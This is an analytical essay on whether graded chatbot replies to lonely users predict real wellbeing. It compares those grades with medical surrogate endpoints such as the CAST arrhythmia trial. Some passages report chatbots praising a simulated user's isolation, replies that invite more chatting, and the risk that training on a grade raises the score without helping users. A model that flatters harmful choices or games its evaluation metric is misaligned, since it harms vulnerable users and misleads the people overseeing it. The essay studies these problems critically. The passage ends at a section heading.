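# Do Better-Graded Chatbot Replies Improve Users' Wellbeing? Response Grades as Surrogate Endpoints

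## What a response grade is and what it is taken to show

Some people talk to chatbots such as ChatGPT for company or comfort. The companies that build chatbots, and a growing number of academic researchers, want to know how well these systems treat users who are lonely or have become attached to them. They mostly judge this by grading replies. A clinician or a second AI model reads one reply or one short conversation and gives it a score, called a response-level grade, based on a written standard.

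A grade describes a piece of text, while the outcome is what happens to the user over the following weeks and months: whether they feel less lonely, how much they see other people, whether their mood lifts, and whether a day without the chatbot distresses them. Outcomes are slow and expensive to measure, and companies release new models every few weeks or months, so developers use the grade instead and treat a rise in it as a sign that users are better off. In medicine, a quicker or cheaper measure that stands in for the outcome people care about is called a surrogate endpoint. Its use rests on the assumption that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. For example, doctors track blood pressure because counting strokes takes years. Medical researchers have formal tests for when such a substitution is safe, and the question here is whether it's safe for chatbot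 grades.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes an example of what the company teaches its models to do. A user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them and explains that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It mentions that people can surprise you and show care in ways that words on a screen can't, offers to be around whenever the user wants to think out loud, and ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier or better than talking to people.

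By OpenAI's standard, then, this is a good reply. In Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, the technology columnist Casey Newton objected to its closing question because it invites the user to keep chatting and explain what they like so much about the chatbot. One could defend the question, since asking someone why people feel difficult is a reasonable way to find out what is wrong. Who is right depends on what users do next, which a closer reading of the reply won't reveal.

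### How OpenAI made its grade

OpenAI starts from documents it calls taxonomies, each a detailed guide to what the model should and shouldn't do in one kind of sensitive conversation. The taxonomy for emotional reliance (turning to a chatbot for comfort, support or company) separates healthy use from warning signs, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. People dispute whether reliance does harm or is mainly a sign that someone already needs help, and OpenAI had to take some position on that to write the guide. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies and rating them for safety.

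For the automated score, OpenAI ran its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that showed signs of emotional reliance, and had a language model check the replies against company policy. The share that passes is the compliance rate. OpenAI's safety report *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a rate of 50.7% for ChatGPT's default model of August 2025 and 97.6% for the version that replaced it on 3 October. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, and warned that error rates on it do not represent ordinary traffic. That is a sensible way to leave room for improvement, but it also means the August model's score is low partly because of how the cases were chosen, which can make the gain look larger.

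Clinicians also graded replies. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, they counted 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o (n=507). This comparison uses a different model from the one behind the jump from 50% to 97%, so the two results don't measure the same change. A 42% fall leaves more than half of the undesired answers in place, which seems slightly at odds with an automated failure rate of 3%. Different test conversations and stricter human graders may each explain some of the gap.

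OpenAI's remaining figure is its estimate that, in recent live traffic, replies falling short of its emotional reliance standard were about 80% less common than with the August model. The company also estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened attachment. Platformer calculated that this share of users is about 1.2 million people a week, but such conversations are still rare enough to be hard to count reliably. OpenAI compared the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and cautioned that small differences in method could change its numbers a good deal.

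The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable 71% to 77% of the time across OpenAI's mental health, suicide and emotional reliance categories. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two raters who each called half the replies undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time, and two who each passed 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). So 71% to 77% could mean moderate agreement or something not far above chance, depending on how lopsided the verdicts were. OpenAI calls it fair. Some of the replies in the 97% would presumably fail if a different clinician applied the same guide.

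None of these figures shows what happened to a user. The prevalence estimate comes closest because it counts people, but it covers only what they typed in one week, and OpenAI gave no before-and-after comparison. Newton hoped the company would publish data six months or a year later on whether its changes had made the harms it tracks less common. In the system cards (published accounts of a model's safety tests) that OpenAI has issued since, the emotional reliance results are still ratings of the model's replies.

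OpenAI uses the taxonomies both to teach the model how to respond and to track how well it responds. A model trained to meet a standard should score better on it, so the rise from 50% to 97% is good evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show whether the standard was the right one. Training on a grade also creates a risk that the grade will rise without any improvement in what it stands for.

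OpenAI has also kept revising its tests. Sixteen days after the October report, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the same August model scored 0.688 on emotional reliance, having previously scored 0.507. The newer GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the test set, 0.785 against 0.812, but early measurements in live traffic showed it doing better, with high statistical confidence. Test and live results can differ because the test conversations are typically very long and OpenAI seeds them with bad replies from past models, so they are closer to a worst case than to typical use. By May 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company had added tests in which a simulated user reacts to whatever the model writes, and it was still looking into disparities between its tests and its live results. In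 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the metric is now called "safe completion rate", and OpenAI advises against comparing scores across cards in general.

A reader therefore can't treat these numbers as a trend. And if two versions of the same company's grade can move in opposite directions for one model, it would be rash to assume that either moves with loneliness. In *GPT 5.5*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's mental health measures record whether the model violated the policy, but not whether the reply helps or harms the user.

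### Graders who agree with graders

Research groups published several other grading schemes in 2026 and gave more detail on how they checked them. In psychological testing, a measure is reliable if different graders, or the same grader on different days, give the same score, and valid if the score tracks what it is meant to measure. Reliability is much easier to show than validity. Ten clinicians could all agree that a reply is warm and keeps proper boundaries, even if it did nothing for the person who got it.

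The most extensive check on an automated grader is in *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 model configurations in conversations of up to 20 turns with the same 200 simulated patients, most of them at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. At least three clinicians rated each of 151 transcripts, and the researchers combined the ratings into a consensus. The automated judge agreed with the consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did. That may be so, but part of the gap arises because a consensus evens out individual errors, so a rater will tend to agree more with it than with a single clinician. The researchers say that they measured "rubric-concordant conversation", and that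 finding out whether people sought help or had fewer symptoms would take a separate study of a working service.

High agreement can also come from easy items. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with simulated adolescents, ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, and the automated judge matched their majority verdict 91% of the time. Most of those verdicts only concerned whether a criterion applied to the conversation. On the 58 that concerned the quality of a reply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what chance would produce, which is respectable but much weaker than the 91% figure suggests.

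In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between nine chatbots and 30 kinds of user. Each kind of user paired a vulnerability, such as depression or insecure attachment, with something the user wanted, such as closeness with the chatbot. Twenty-seven clinicians then gave 488 ratings of how concerning individual chatbot turns were. An automated judge's scores correlated with the clinicians' ratings at 0.49, while two clinicians' ratings of the same turn correlated at 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which was not very well. Two automated judges from different companies correlated at 0.91, but they scored whole conversations, which are easier to score than single turns. A psychiatrist on the research team who also scored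 whole conversations agreed with the judge fairly well (0.73 on a measure of absolute agreement). Still, the higher agreement between automated judges is what one would expect if they shared assumptions that clinicians do not.

The score also depends on the grader. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used three AI judges to score 20 models on the 610 mental health conversations in a large OpenAI medical benchmark. The judges ranked the models almost identically but differed in strictness. The most lenient scored 0.077 above the average and the strictest 0.045 below it, while the five best models were within 0.017 of one another. A company that switched judges between releases could therefore see its score change by more than the gap between the leading models. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) replaced discontinued judges with newer models and gave them identical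 replies to grade. Scores fell on almost every measure, most of all on active listening, empathy and holistic understanding, while safety scores changed less. Empathy and listening are presumably much of what a lonely user comes for, so the least stable part of the grade may be the part that matters most to them.

Grades also depend on which standard the graders apply. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, scored ten models on 809 criteria, including a set on emotional dependence. The majority of an expert panel agreed with their automated judge in 83.3% of the cases the panel reviewed. Under one criterion, a model fails if it writes messages that may solicit further conversation, and models passed it 1.7% of the time. OpenAI's specimen reply, which offers to be there anytime and closes with a question, might well fail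 it. The same sentences could therefore be exemplary under one written standard and a fault under another, even if the graders applying each standard were perfectly reliable. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that researchers still have to relate the behaviours scored in ImpactBench to validated human outcomes.

Scores on different parts of the same rubric can move in opposite directions. Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, sent 80 invented messages from struggling users to six models under three sets of instructions. Compared with no instructions, telling the model to validate the user's feelings strongly raised the average empathy score from 1.69 to 1.84 out of 2, but lowered the score for suggesting human or professional help from 1.26 to 0.75. Grading for empathy alone would therefore have shown an improvement. The loss of safety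 was especially large on messages about loneliness and isolation. One simulated user wanted encouragement to extend a run of days without speaking to anyone, and several replies praised this, one of them as "fierce independence". Lalwani and Salam validated their automated judge only against their own ratings of 144 replies, so the exact sizes of these changes are somewhat uncertain.

### From the reply to the user's life

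A better grade means a better-off user only if a good reply leads to a good conversation, the conversation changes how the person uses the chatbot, and that change carries over into their life outside the chat. Each of these steps could fail separately.

There is some evidence that one reply can affect the rest of a conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues took simulated conversations, replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning message with a safer one, and let the conversations continue. The chatbot's later messages were less concerning than in unaltered copies, and the difference lasted through the five further turns they tracked. This evidence is limited to simulated users and to the chatbot's own conduct.

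The same study also shows how grading replies one by one can miss the problem. Concern rose as conversations went on, and the trouble often came from messages that would be fine in isolation. Reassurance is kind, but giving it on every turn to someone who fears abandonment and keeps asking for it can feed the fear. OpenAI's newer tests score every message in an evolving conversation, which will catch a model that drifts into breaking policy. But if no single message breaks policy, the conversation still scores 100%, even if the messages are harmful in combination.

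The next step is from the conversation to the pattern of use. After a thoughtful reply, the user from the opening example might message a friend. They might instead take the reply as further proof that the chatbot is nicer than people and come back sooner, or find it preachy and move to a companion app that doesn't lecture them. If the most attached users left this way, OpenAI's compliance rate in live traffic could even improve, because the sample would no longer include their messages, which are the hardest to answer well.

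A response grade may also cover little of a person's experience. If about 0.03% of messages show signs of attachment, a reliance grade for those messages leaves out nearly all of what ChatGPT and its users say to each other. Habits may well form in the rest, through ordinary friendly help at any hour from a system that remembers previous conversations. A company could perfect its replies to declarations of attachment without changing what produces the attachment.

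Users who spend less time with a chatbot don't necessarily spend more time with people. How much they gain by cutting back depends on whether the chatbot was displacing something that would have done them good. Someone who had been skipping evenings with friends to chat stands to gain a lot from a reply that points them back towards those friends. For someone recently bereaved, housebound, or new to a city, the same reply may take away some comfort and put nothing in its place, because they may have no one to see. The reply would get the same grade in both cases, so the average grade can't show how many users are in each position.

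## Surrogate endpoints in medicine and the tests they must pass

A medical trial should ideally measure what matters to patients. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming describe this as how a patient feels, functions or survives. Trials that measure these outcomes can be expensive because they need many patients. Suppose that 4% of patients with a condition die within a year and that a new drug would cut this to 3%. A trial would need more than 10,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Blood pressure changes within weeks in most people who take a drug for it, so a trial that measures only blood pressure often needs only a few hundred. Some outcomes are also unpleasant to measure, and others are affected by so many things that the effect of one treatment is hard to detect.

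Doctors prefer a surrogate when there is a biological reason for it to track the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors treating irregular heartbeats had such a surrogate and drugs that worked very well on it.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats often cause no symptoms, but survivors who have more of them are more likely to die, even among people whose hearts pump equally well. Many sudden deaths after a heart attack happen when the ventricles fall into a fast or chaotic rhythm. It therefore seemed reasonable that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would prevent some of those deaths.

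Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them very effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for life-threatening rhythms and some milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also prescribed the drugs widely for benign extra beats. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reported the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people nationwide were taking one or the other.

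Nobody had shown that this saved lives, so the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a summary of the design, gives a start date of June 1987 and a target of 4,400 patients at 27 centres. Every patient first took one of the drugs openly while doctors checked whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. This design favoured the drugs because it excluded everyone in whom they had failed to improve the surrogate.

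In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results and found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The institute stopped that part of the trial within days. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). That is about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 people treated.

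Doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died from them, compared with 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mainly new heart attacks with shock, killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Deaths unrelated to the heart showed no excess, with 3 on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

Rates of non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure, angina and repeat heart attacks did not differ between the groups. Without the placebo group, a doctor who treated a few dozen such patients would have had little reason to blame the drug. The extra beats would have disappeared, side effects would have been no more common than usual, and perhaps one or two patients, already at high risk, would have died.

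The investigators could not explain in their final report why the drugs killed people. Maloney thought that an antiarrhythmic drug might turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make such a rhythm more likely when the heart's blood supply fails. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, which did no better. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. The investigators stopped the trial early once it was clear that a benefit was very unlikely.

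CAST enrolled only people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial never included. That objection is fair, and evidence that a surrogate works in one group of patients may likewise not carry over to another. Maloney also pointed out that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, improve survival in patients like those in CAST, apparently for reasons that have little to do with suppressing extra beats. Ranking drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats would therefore have put the drugs that increased deaths in CAST above beta blockers.

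### How surrogates fail

The biostatisticians Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, used CAST and similar cases to explain how a measure can predict an outcome well and still be a bad guide to treatment. They note that a disease usually causes harm through several pathways, and a surrogate may lie on only some of them or on none.

If the surrogate lies on none of the causal pathways from the disease to the outcome, it is a by-product of the disease, and changing it does not improve the outcome. An ice bath, for example, lowers a fever without treating the infection. The fever may still closely track how sick the patient is, so a correlation between surrogate and outcome is weak evidence that changing the surrogate will help.

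A surrogate can also be on one causal pathway from a disease to its harms while most of the harm comes through others. A treatment that acts only through the surrogate will then help less than the change in the surrogate suggests, and perhaps not noticeably.

A surrogate endpoint can also lead researchers to reject a good treatment. Interferon gamma treats chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which white blood cells struggle to kill bacteria. Researchers expected it to work by restoring the cells' output of superoxide, a chemical they use against bacteria. In a trial of 128 patients, it did not detectably change superoxide production, but it cut the number of serious infections by about two thirds. A short trial with superoxide as its endpoint would have missed this benefit.

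Fleming and DeMets worried most about treatments that bypass the surrogate and affect the outcome through some action unrelated to the disease process. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, as their makers said, but also affected the heart in another way. Similarly, in a trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35% relative to placebo, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, against 24 in the placebo group. Fluoride apparently made bone denser in some places but more fragile overall.

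Bypass effects are especially dangerous because nobody is looking for them. Researchers can study the link between a surrogate and an outcome for decades, as they did with extra heartbeats, without learning anything about the side effects of a drug that does not yet exist. A treatment that acts more strongly on the surrogate may well have larger bypass effects, so a large improvement in the surrogate is not necessarily reassuring.

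### Prentice's criteria

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice had already tried to turn these worries into a formal test. He defined surrogates by their use in comparing treatments. A measure is a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The definition requires only this yes-or-no link. Prentice thought that requiring a surrogate to predict the size of the benefit would be much harder to apply.

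Checking the definition directly would take a large number of trials, so Prentice derived conditions that a researcher can examine in one. Statisticians now usually set them out as four:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

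The fourth condition is f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S), where T is the outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. The left side is the distribution of outcomes among people with a given surrogate value and treatment, and the right side is the distribution among everyone with that surrogate value. If the two are equal, the whole effect of the treatment passes through the surrogate. In CAST, the condition would have required two patients with the same number of extra beats to have the same risk of death whether or not they took flecainide. But the patients on the drug had fewer extra beats and died more often.

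The condition refers to a particular treatment, so a measure that is a surrogate for one treatment may not be one for another. In Prentice's example, researchers could reasonably compare two anti-smoking education programmes by how much people smoke afterwards, without waiting to see who develops lung cancer. The same measure would be useless for a pill meant to protect the lungs of people who keep smoking, because any benefit would not come from their smoking less. Evidence can still extend to closely related treatments, such as other versions of the same education programme.

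Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about whether many surrogates would pass. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, a large American study of men at high risk of heart disease, the treated group improved on blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, all of which cause heart disease, but deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected. Prentice suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to have its full effect and may never undo the harm from earlier exposure. So a man whose cholesterol has just fallen may not be as safe as one whose cholesterol has always been that low.

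The criteria are also awkward to use. The second requires a demonstrated effect on the outcome, and once researchers have that, they hardly need the surrogate. The fourth requires them to show that no effect remains after they adjust for the surrogate, but failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. A small, noisy trial will pass the fourth condition more easily than a large one, because it is less likely to detect any remaining effect.

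A subtler problem is that the surrogate and the outcome can share a common cause. Chance decides who gets the treatment in a trial, but not who ends up with a good surrogate value, and people with a good value may have been healthier to begin with. Adjusting for the surrogate then mixes the effect of the treatment with differences between people, so the analysis can find an effect that bypasses the surrogate when there is none, or miss one that exists. Because of this problem, which *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses, a treatment can satisfy Prentice's criteria without the surrogate being the reason it works. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describe the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use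 in practice.

### Why the proportion explained misleads

In 1992 the statistician Laurence Freedman and colleagues tried to replace the yes-or-no fourth condition with a percentage. They estimated the effect of the treatment on the outcome, β, and then estimated it again after adjusting for the surrogate, βS. The proportion explained is 1 − βS/β, which would be 100% for a perfect surrogate. If a treatment adds ten months of life overall, but only two months when patients with the same surrogate value are compared, the surrogate explains 80% of the effect.

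The proportion of a treatment effect explained by a surrogate isn't really a proportion, because it can exceed 100%. In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) calculated it for two large trials in advanced ovarian cancer, with time until the cancer progressed as the surrogate for survival. The treatment effect was 0.149 on a logarithmic scale before adjusting for the surrogate and −0.051 after, so the surrogate "explained" 134% of the effect, with a plausible range of 73% to 195%.

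Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002) explain in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* why the proportion explained can be nonsensical. It equals λ × ρ × α/β, where α and β are the effects of the treatment on the surrogate and on the outcome, ρ is the correlation between surrogate and outcome among people who had the same treatment, and λ is the spread of the outcome among those people divided by the spread of the surrogate. Researchers can learn about the surrogate from ρ and α/β, but λ mostly reflects how variable the two measures are. If clinics moved to an instrument that halved the spread of the surrogate between patients, and the correlation and the treatment effects stayed the same, the proportion explained would double.

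The formula also divides by β, so when the treatment has little effect on the outcome, the proportion can take almost any value. Weak effects are common in the trials for which people want a surrogate. The table gives results from five datasets that Molenberghs and colleagues analysed. Its last two columns come from the method they recommend instead.

| Condition | Surrogate | Outcome | Proportion explained (95% interval) | Individual-level R² | Trial-level R² |
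|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Time to progression or death | Survival | 1.34 (0.73 to 1.95) | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Macular degeneration | Change in vision at 6 months | Change in vision at 1 year | 0.61 (−0.19 to 1.41) | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Advanced colorectal cancer | Time to progression or death | Survival | 0.51 (−4.97 to 5.99) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Schizophrenia, five trials | 30-item symptom scale | Doctor's overall rating | 0.81 (0.46 to 1.67) | 0.51 | 0.56 |
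| Schizophrenia, one trial of dose timing | 30-item symptom scale | Doctor's overall rating | −0.94 (unbounded) | 0.55 | 0.70 |

### Comparing effects across trials

A single trial gives one effect on the surrogate and one effect on the outcome. A researcher can divide one by the other and hope the ratio holds for the next treatment, but with one data point there's no way to check. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed collecting many trials that measured both, and looking at whether the two effects move together. For each trial they fit a pair of equations:

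surrogate = baseline + α × treatment + individual variation

outcome = baseline + β × treatment + individual variation

The method yields two measures. The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between the two "individual variation" terms. It measures how strongly better surrogate values go with better outcomes among people in the same trial who got the same treatment. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β across trials that one can predict from each trial's α and its baseline on the surrogate. If the trial-level R² is 1 and the pattern holds, a researcher who knows a new treatment's effect on the surrogate can predict its effect on the outcome exactly.

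A doctor who wants to predict how a particular patient will do can use the individual-level R², but someone choosing between treatments needs the trial-level R². In advanced colorectal cancer, patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer, but across trials, treatments' effects on shrinkage were a very poor predictor of their effects on survival. This may be partly because patients whose tumours shrank tended to have milder disease anyway, and a drug that shrinks more tumours does not make those patients' disease milder.

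Researchers often have too few trials for this method. The ovarian cancer set had only four, so Molenberghs and colleagues treated most of the hospitals as if each had run its own small trial, which gave 50 units. This is a reasonable way to use limited data, but every hospital compared the same two drug combinations, so the high R² of 0.94 is evidence about those drugs and much weaker evidence about a new one. The surrogate also has little practical value, because ovarian cancer can take years to progress and patients then typically die within months, so using it saves hardly any time.

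The schizophrenia rows are perhaps closest to chatbot grades, since both the surrogate and the outcome are human ratings of how someone is doing. Even so, the trial-level R² values were 0.56 and 0.70, and Molenberghs and colleagues doubted that the symptom scale could simply replace the doctor's overall rating.

### A surrogate that has held up

*Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) tested disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival in early colorectal cancer. At this stage, surgeons can remove the tumour, and most of the uncertainty is about whether it will return. Among 10,255 patients in ten randomized trials, the correlation between disease-free and overall survival was 0.96 at the individual level. Across trials, the correlation between the treatment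 effects on the two endpoints was 0.94, or an R² of about 0.88.

They measured effects as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.80 means that, at any given time, treated patients are 20% less likely than the others to have the event. On the line that Buyse and colleagues fitted through the ten trials, a hazard ratio of 0.80 for disease-free survival corresponds to one of about 0.82 for overall survival, so the expected benefit is nearly as large. This is biologically plausible because the return of the cancer is the main cause of death in these patients. Part of the agreement also comes from how the measures are defined, because a death without recurrence counts as an event in both.

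Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) introduced the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can predict any effect on the outcome. A correlation, even one of 0.94, does not show how large this effect is. To find it, a researcher fits a line through the trials, with 95% limits for where the next trial might fall, and finds the point at which those limits exclude zero benefit. The weaker the trial-level association, the wider the limits and the larger the effect a new treatment must show, and with a very weak surrogate no realistic effect would be enough.

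In early colorectal cancer the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93, meaning that a 7% reduction in recurrence or death would be enough to predict some gain in survival. To show this with some certainty, a new trial should have a confidence interval that lies entirely below 0.93.

The same paper shows how much one trial can affect the results when there are few trials. In ten other trials of advanced colorectal cancer, with 3,089 patients, Buyse and colleagues examined time to progression or death and found a correlation of 0.99 between treatment effects. One trial of 150 patients had unusually large benefits on both measures. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.74 and the threshold moved from a hazard ratio of 0.86 to 0.77, a much stricter requirement. They found nothing wrong with the trial and kept it in, but a result that depends so heavily on one small trial is hard to rely on. An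 earlier analysis of two different trials in the same disease had found a very poor correlation between the effects. Those two trials had tested a treatment that did nothing on average, so there was little variation in effects to correlate. Buyse and colleagues concluded that a convincing validation needs trials of several treatments that differ in how well they work. They also noted that their trials had tested conventional chemotherapy and that the pattern might not hold for newer drugs with a different mechanism.

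### Which test regulators rely on

Health technology assessment bodies advise health systems on which treatments to pay for, and must decide what a surrogate result is worth in money. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025) describes a framework, widely accepted by these bodies, that ranks the evidence in three levels. The lowest is biological plausibility, a good reason to think that the surrogate lies on the path from disease to outcome. The next is an individual-level association between the surrogate and the outcome. The highest, which carries the most weight in decisions, is a trial-level association from randomized trials that measured both. Before CAST, extra heartbeats after a heart attack had support as a surrogate at the lower two levels but not at the highest.

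The FDA accepts weaker evidence when patients have few alternatives. Under its accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, it can approve a drug for a serious condition based on the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must also run confirmatory trials that measure the benefit itself, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they fail. The FDA tends to reach a final decision sooner when the confirmatory trial has already begun at the time of the accelerated approval.

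Accelerated approval allows a drug to be sold on the basis of an unproven surrogate while further trials test whether it helps patients, and sometimes those trials find no benefit or are never finished. The FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, then revoked that approval in 2011 after the further trials it had required found no gain in survival. In June 2021 it gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm), which clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, although none of the 11 members of its advisory committee had recommended approval. The maker, Biogen, abandoned the drug in 2024 before completing the confirmatory trial.

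### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. CAST is the standard example in medicine. The simple example that follows uses invented numbers, not estimates of what any chatbot does.

Suppose a company adopts a new response policy, meaning a new rule or new training that decides how its chatbot replies to lonely users. Graders score the replies on a ten-point scale. Assume that:

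- each extra grade point lowers a user's loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations (SD), a standard deviation being the normal spread of loneliness scores between people;
- each extra minute of daily use raises loneliness by 0.01 SD, because it displaces some contact with other people;
- the new policy raises the average grade by one point, and users like the replies enough to spend eight more minutes a day with the chatbot.

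The better replies change loneliness by 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05 SD. The extra use changes it by 8 × 0.01 = +0.08 SD. The net effect is +0.03 SD, so the average user ends up slightly lonelier. The policy would have reduced loneliness if it had added fewer than five minutes of use.

The grades would not reveal this harm, because it comes through time spent using the chatbot, which the grades don't measure. The graders are right that the new replies are better, and a better reply makes a user less lonely, other things being equal. If the company surveyed its users under either policy, it would find that those with better-graded replies were less lonely, provided that the grade was unrelated to how long people used the chatbot.

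The grade fails Prentice's fourth condition, as it should. Among users whose replies get the same grade, those under the new policy are 0.08 SD lonelier on average than those under the old one because of the extra minutes, so knowing the policy still helps to predict loneliness after the grade is known. The proportion explained is 1 − 0.08/0.03, or about −167%, which might at least raise suspicion about the grade as a surrogate.

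The trial-level test is more useful for detecting the problem. Suppose the company tries many policies, and each adds eight minutes of use for every grade point it gains. A policy that raises the grade by half a point then raises loneliness by 0.015 SD, and one that raises it by two points raises loneliness by 0.06 SD. The trial-level R² is 1, but the line slopes the wrong way, so a higher grade reliably predicts harm. If some policies raise the grade without adding use and others add a lot, the points scatter and the R² falls. The direction and steepness of the line therefore matter as much as how closely the trials fit it.

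An effect of 0.03 SD is far too small for any one person to notice. A simple trial would need about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The need for such a large trial is a large part of why a company would want a surrogate, and also why it could get the direction of the effect wrong without anyone finding out. Across a service with hundreds of millions of users, though, even a very small average effect could reflect real harm to a minority of them.

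### The tests a response grade would face

For chatbots, the equivalent of biological plausibility is a plausible account of how a better-graded reply changes someone's life outside the chat. Under Prentice's definition, the account must also concern the treatment, which here is the change in response policy, so explaining why kind words are good for people in general is not enough.

For the individual-level test, researchers would follow users for weeks or months and check whether those who got better-graded replies did better afterwards. Common causes of grades and outcomes are a particular worry with conversation because the user writes half of it. Someone who is coping well may send messages that are easier to answer well, and so have both a high average grade and a good outcome for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Adjusting for how lonely users were at the start would remove part of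 this problem. Researchers would have to assign users to policies at random to test Prentice's fourth condition, that users with the same grades under two policies end up equally well off.

The trial-level test is the one that matters for a company deciding whether to release a model with a higher grade. It requires a set of randomized comparisons between response policies, each measuring both the grade and an outcome such as loneliness or time spent with other people. The ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer show that a set of ten can leave the question largely unsettled when one trial is unusual. The set should include policies that change the grade a lot and policies that barely change it, because the method needs that variation. Economists have a related tool, the surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures into one prediction of a long-term outcome. It could include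 minutes of use alongside the grade.

If the trial-level association were strong enough and in the right direction, researchers could calculate a surrogate threshold effect, such as the smallest rise in a grade that would predict a fall in loneliness. They could then compare the jump in OpenAI's compliance rate with that threshold. Until such trials exist, the closest parallel in medicine is accelerated approval. Under a similar rule, a company could release a model because its grade improved, but it would also have to be running a trial that measured outcomes.

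Any validation would also apply only to the kind of change it tested. Prentice accepted smoking as a surrogate for education programmes but not for protective drugs, because a drug could work without changing how much people smoke. Similarly, a grade validated on changes to the wording of replies might be a poor guide to the effects of giving the chatbot a voice or a longer memory, since those could affect how attached people become without altering how any single reply reads.

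## How loneliness and emotional dependence are measured

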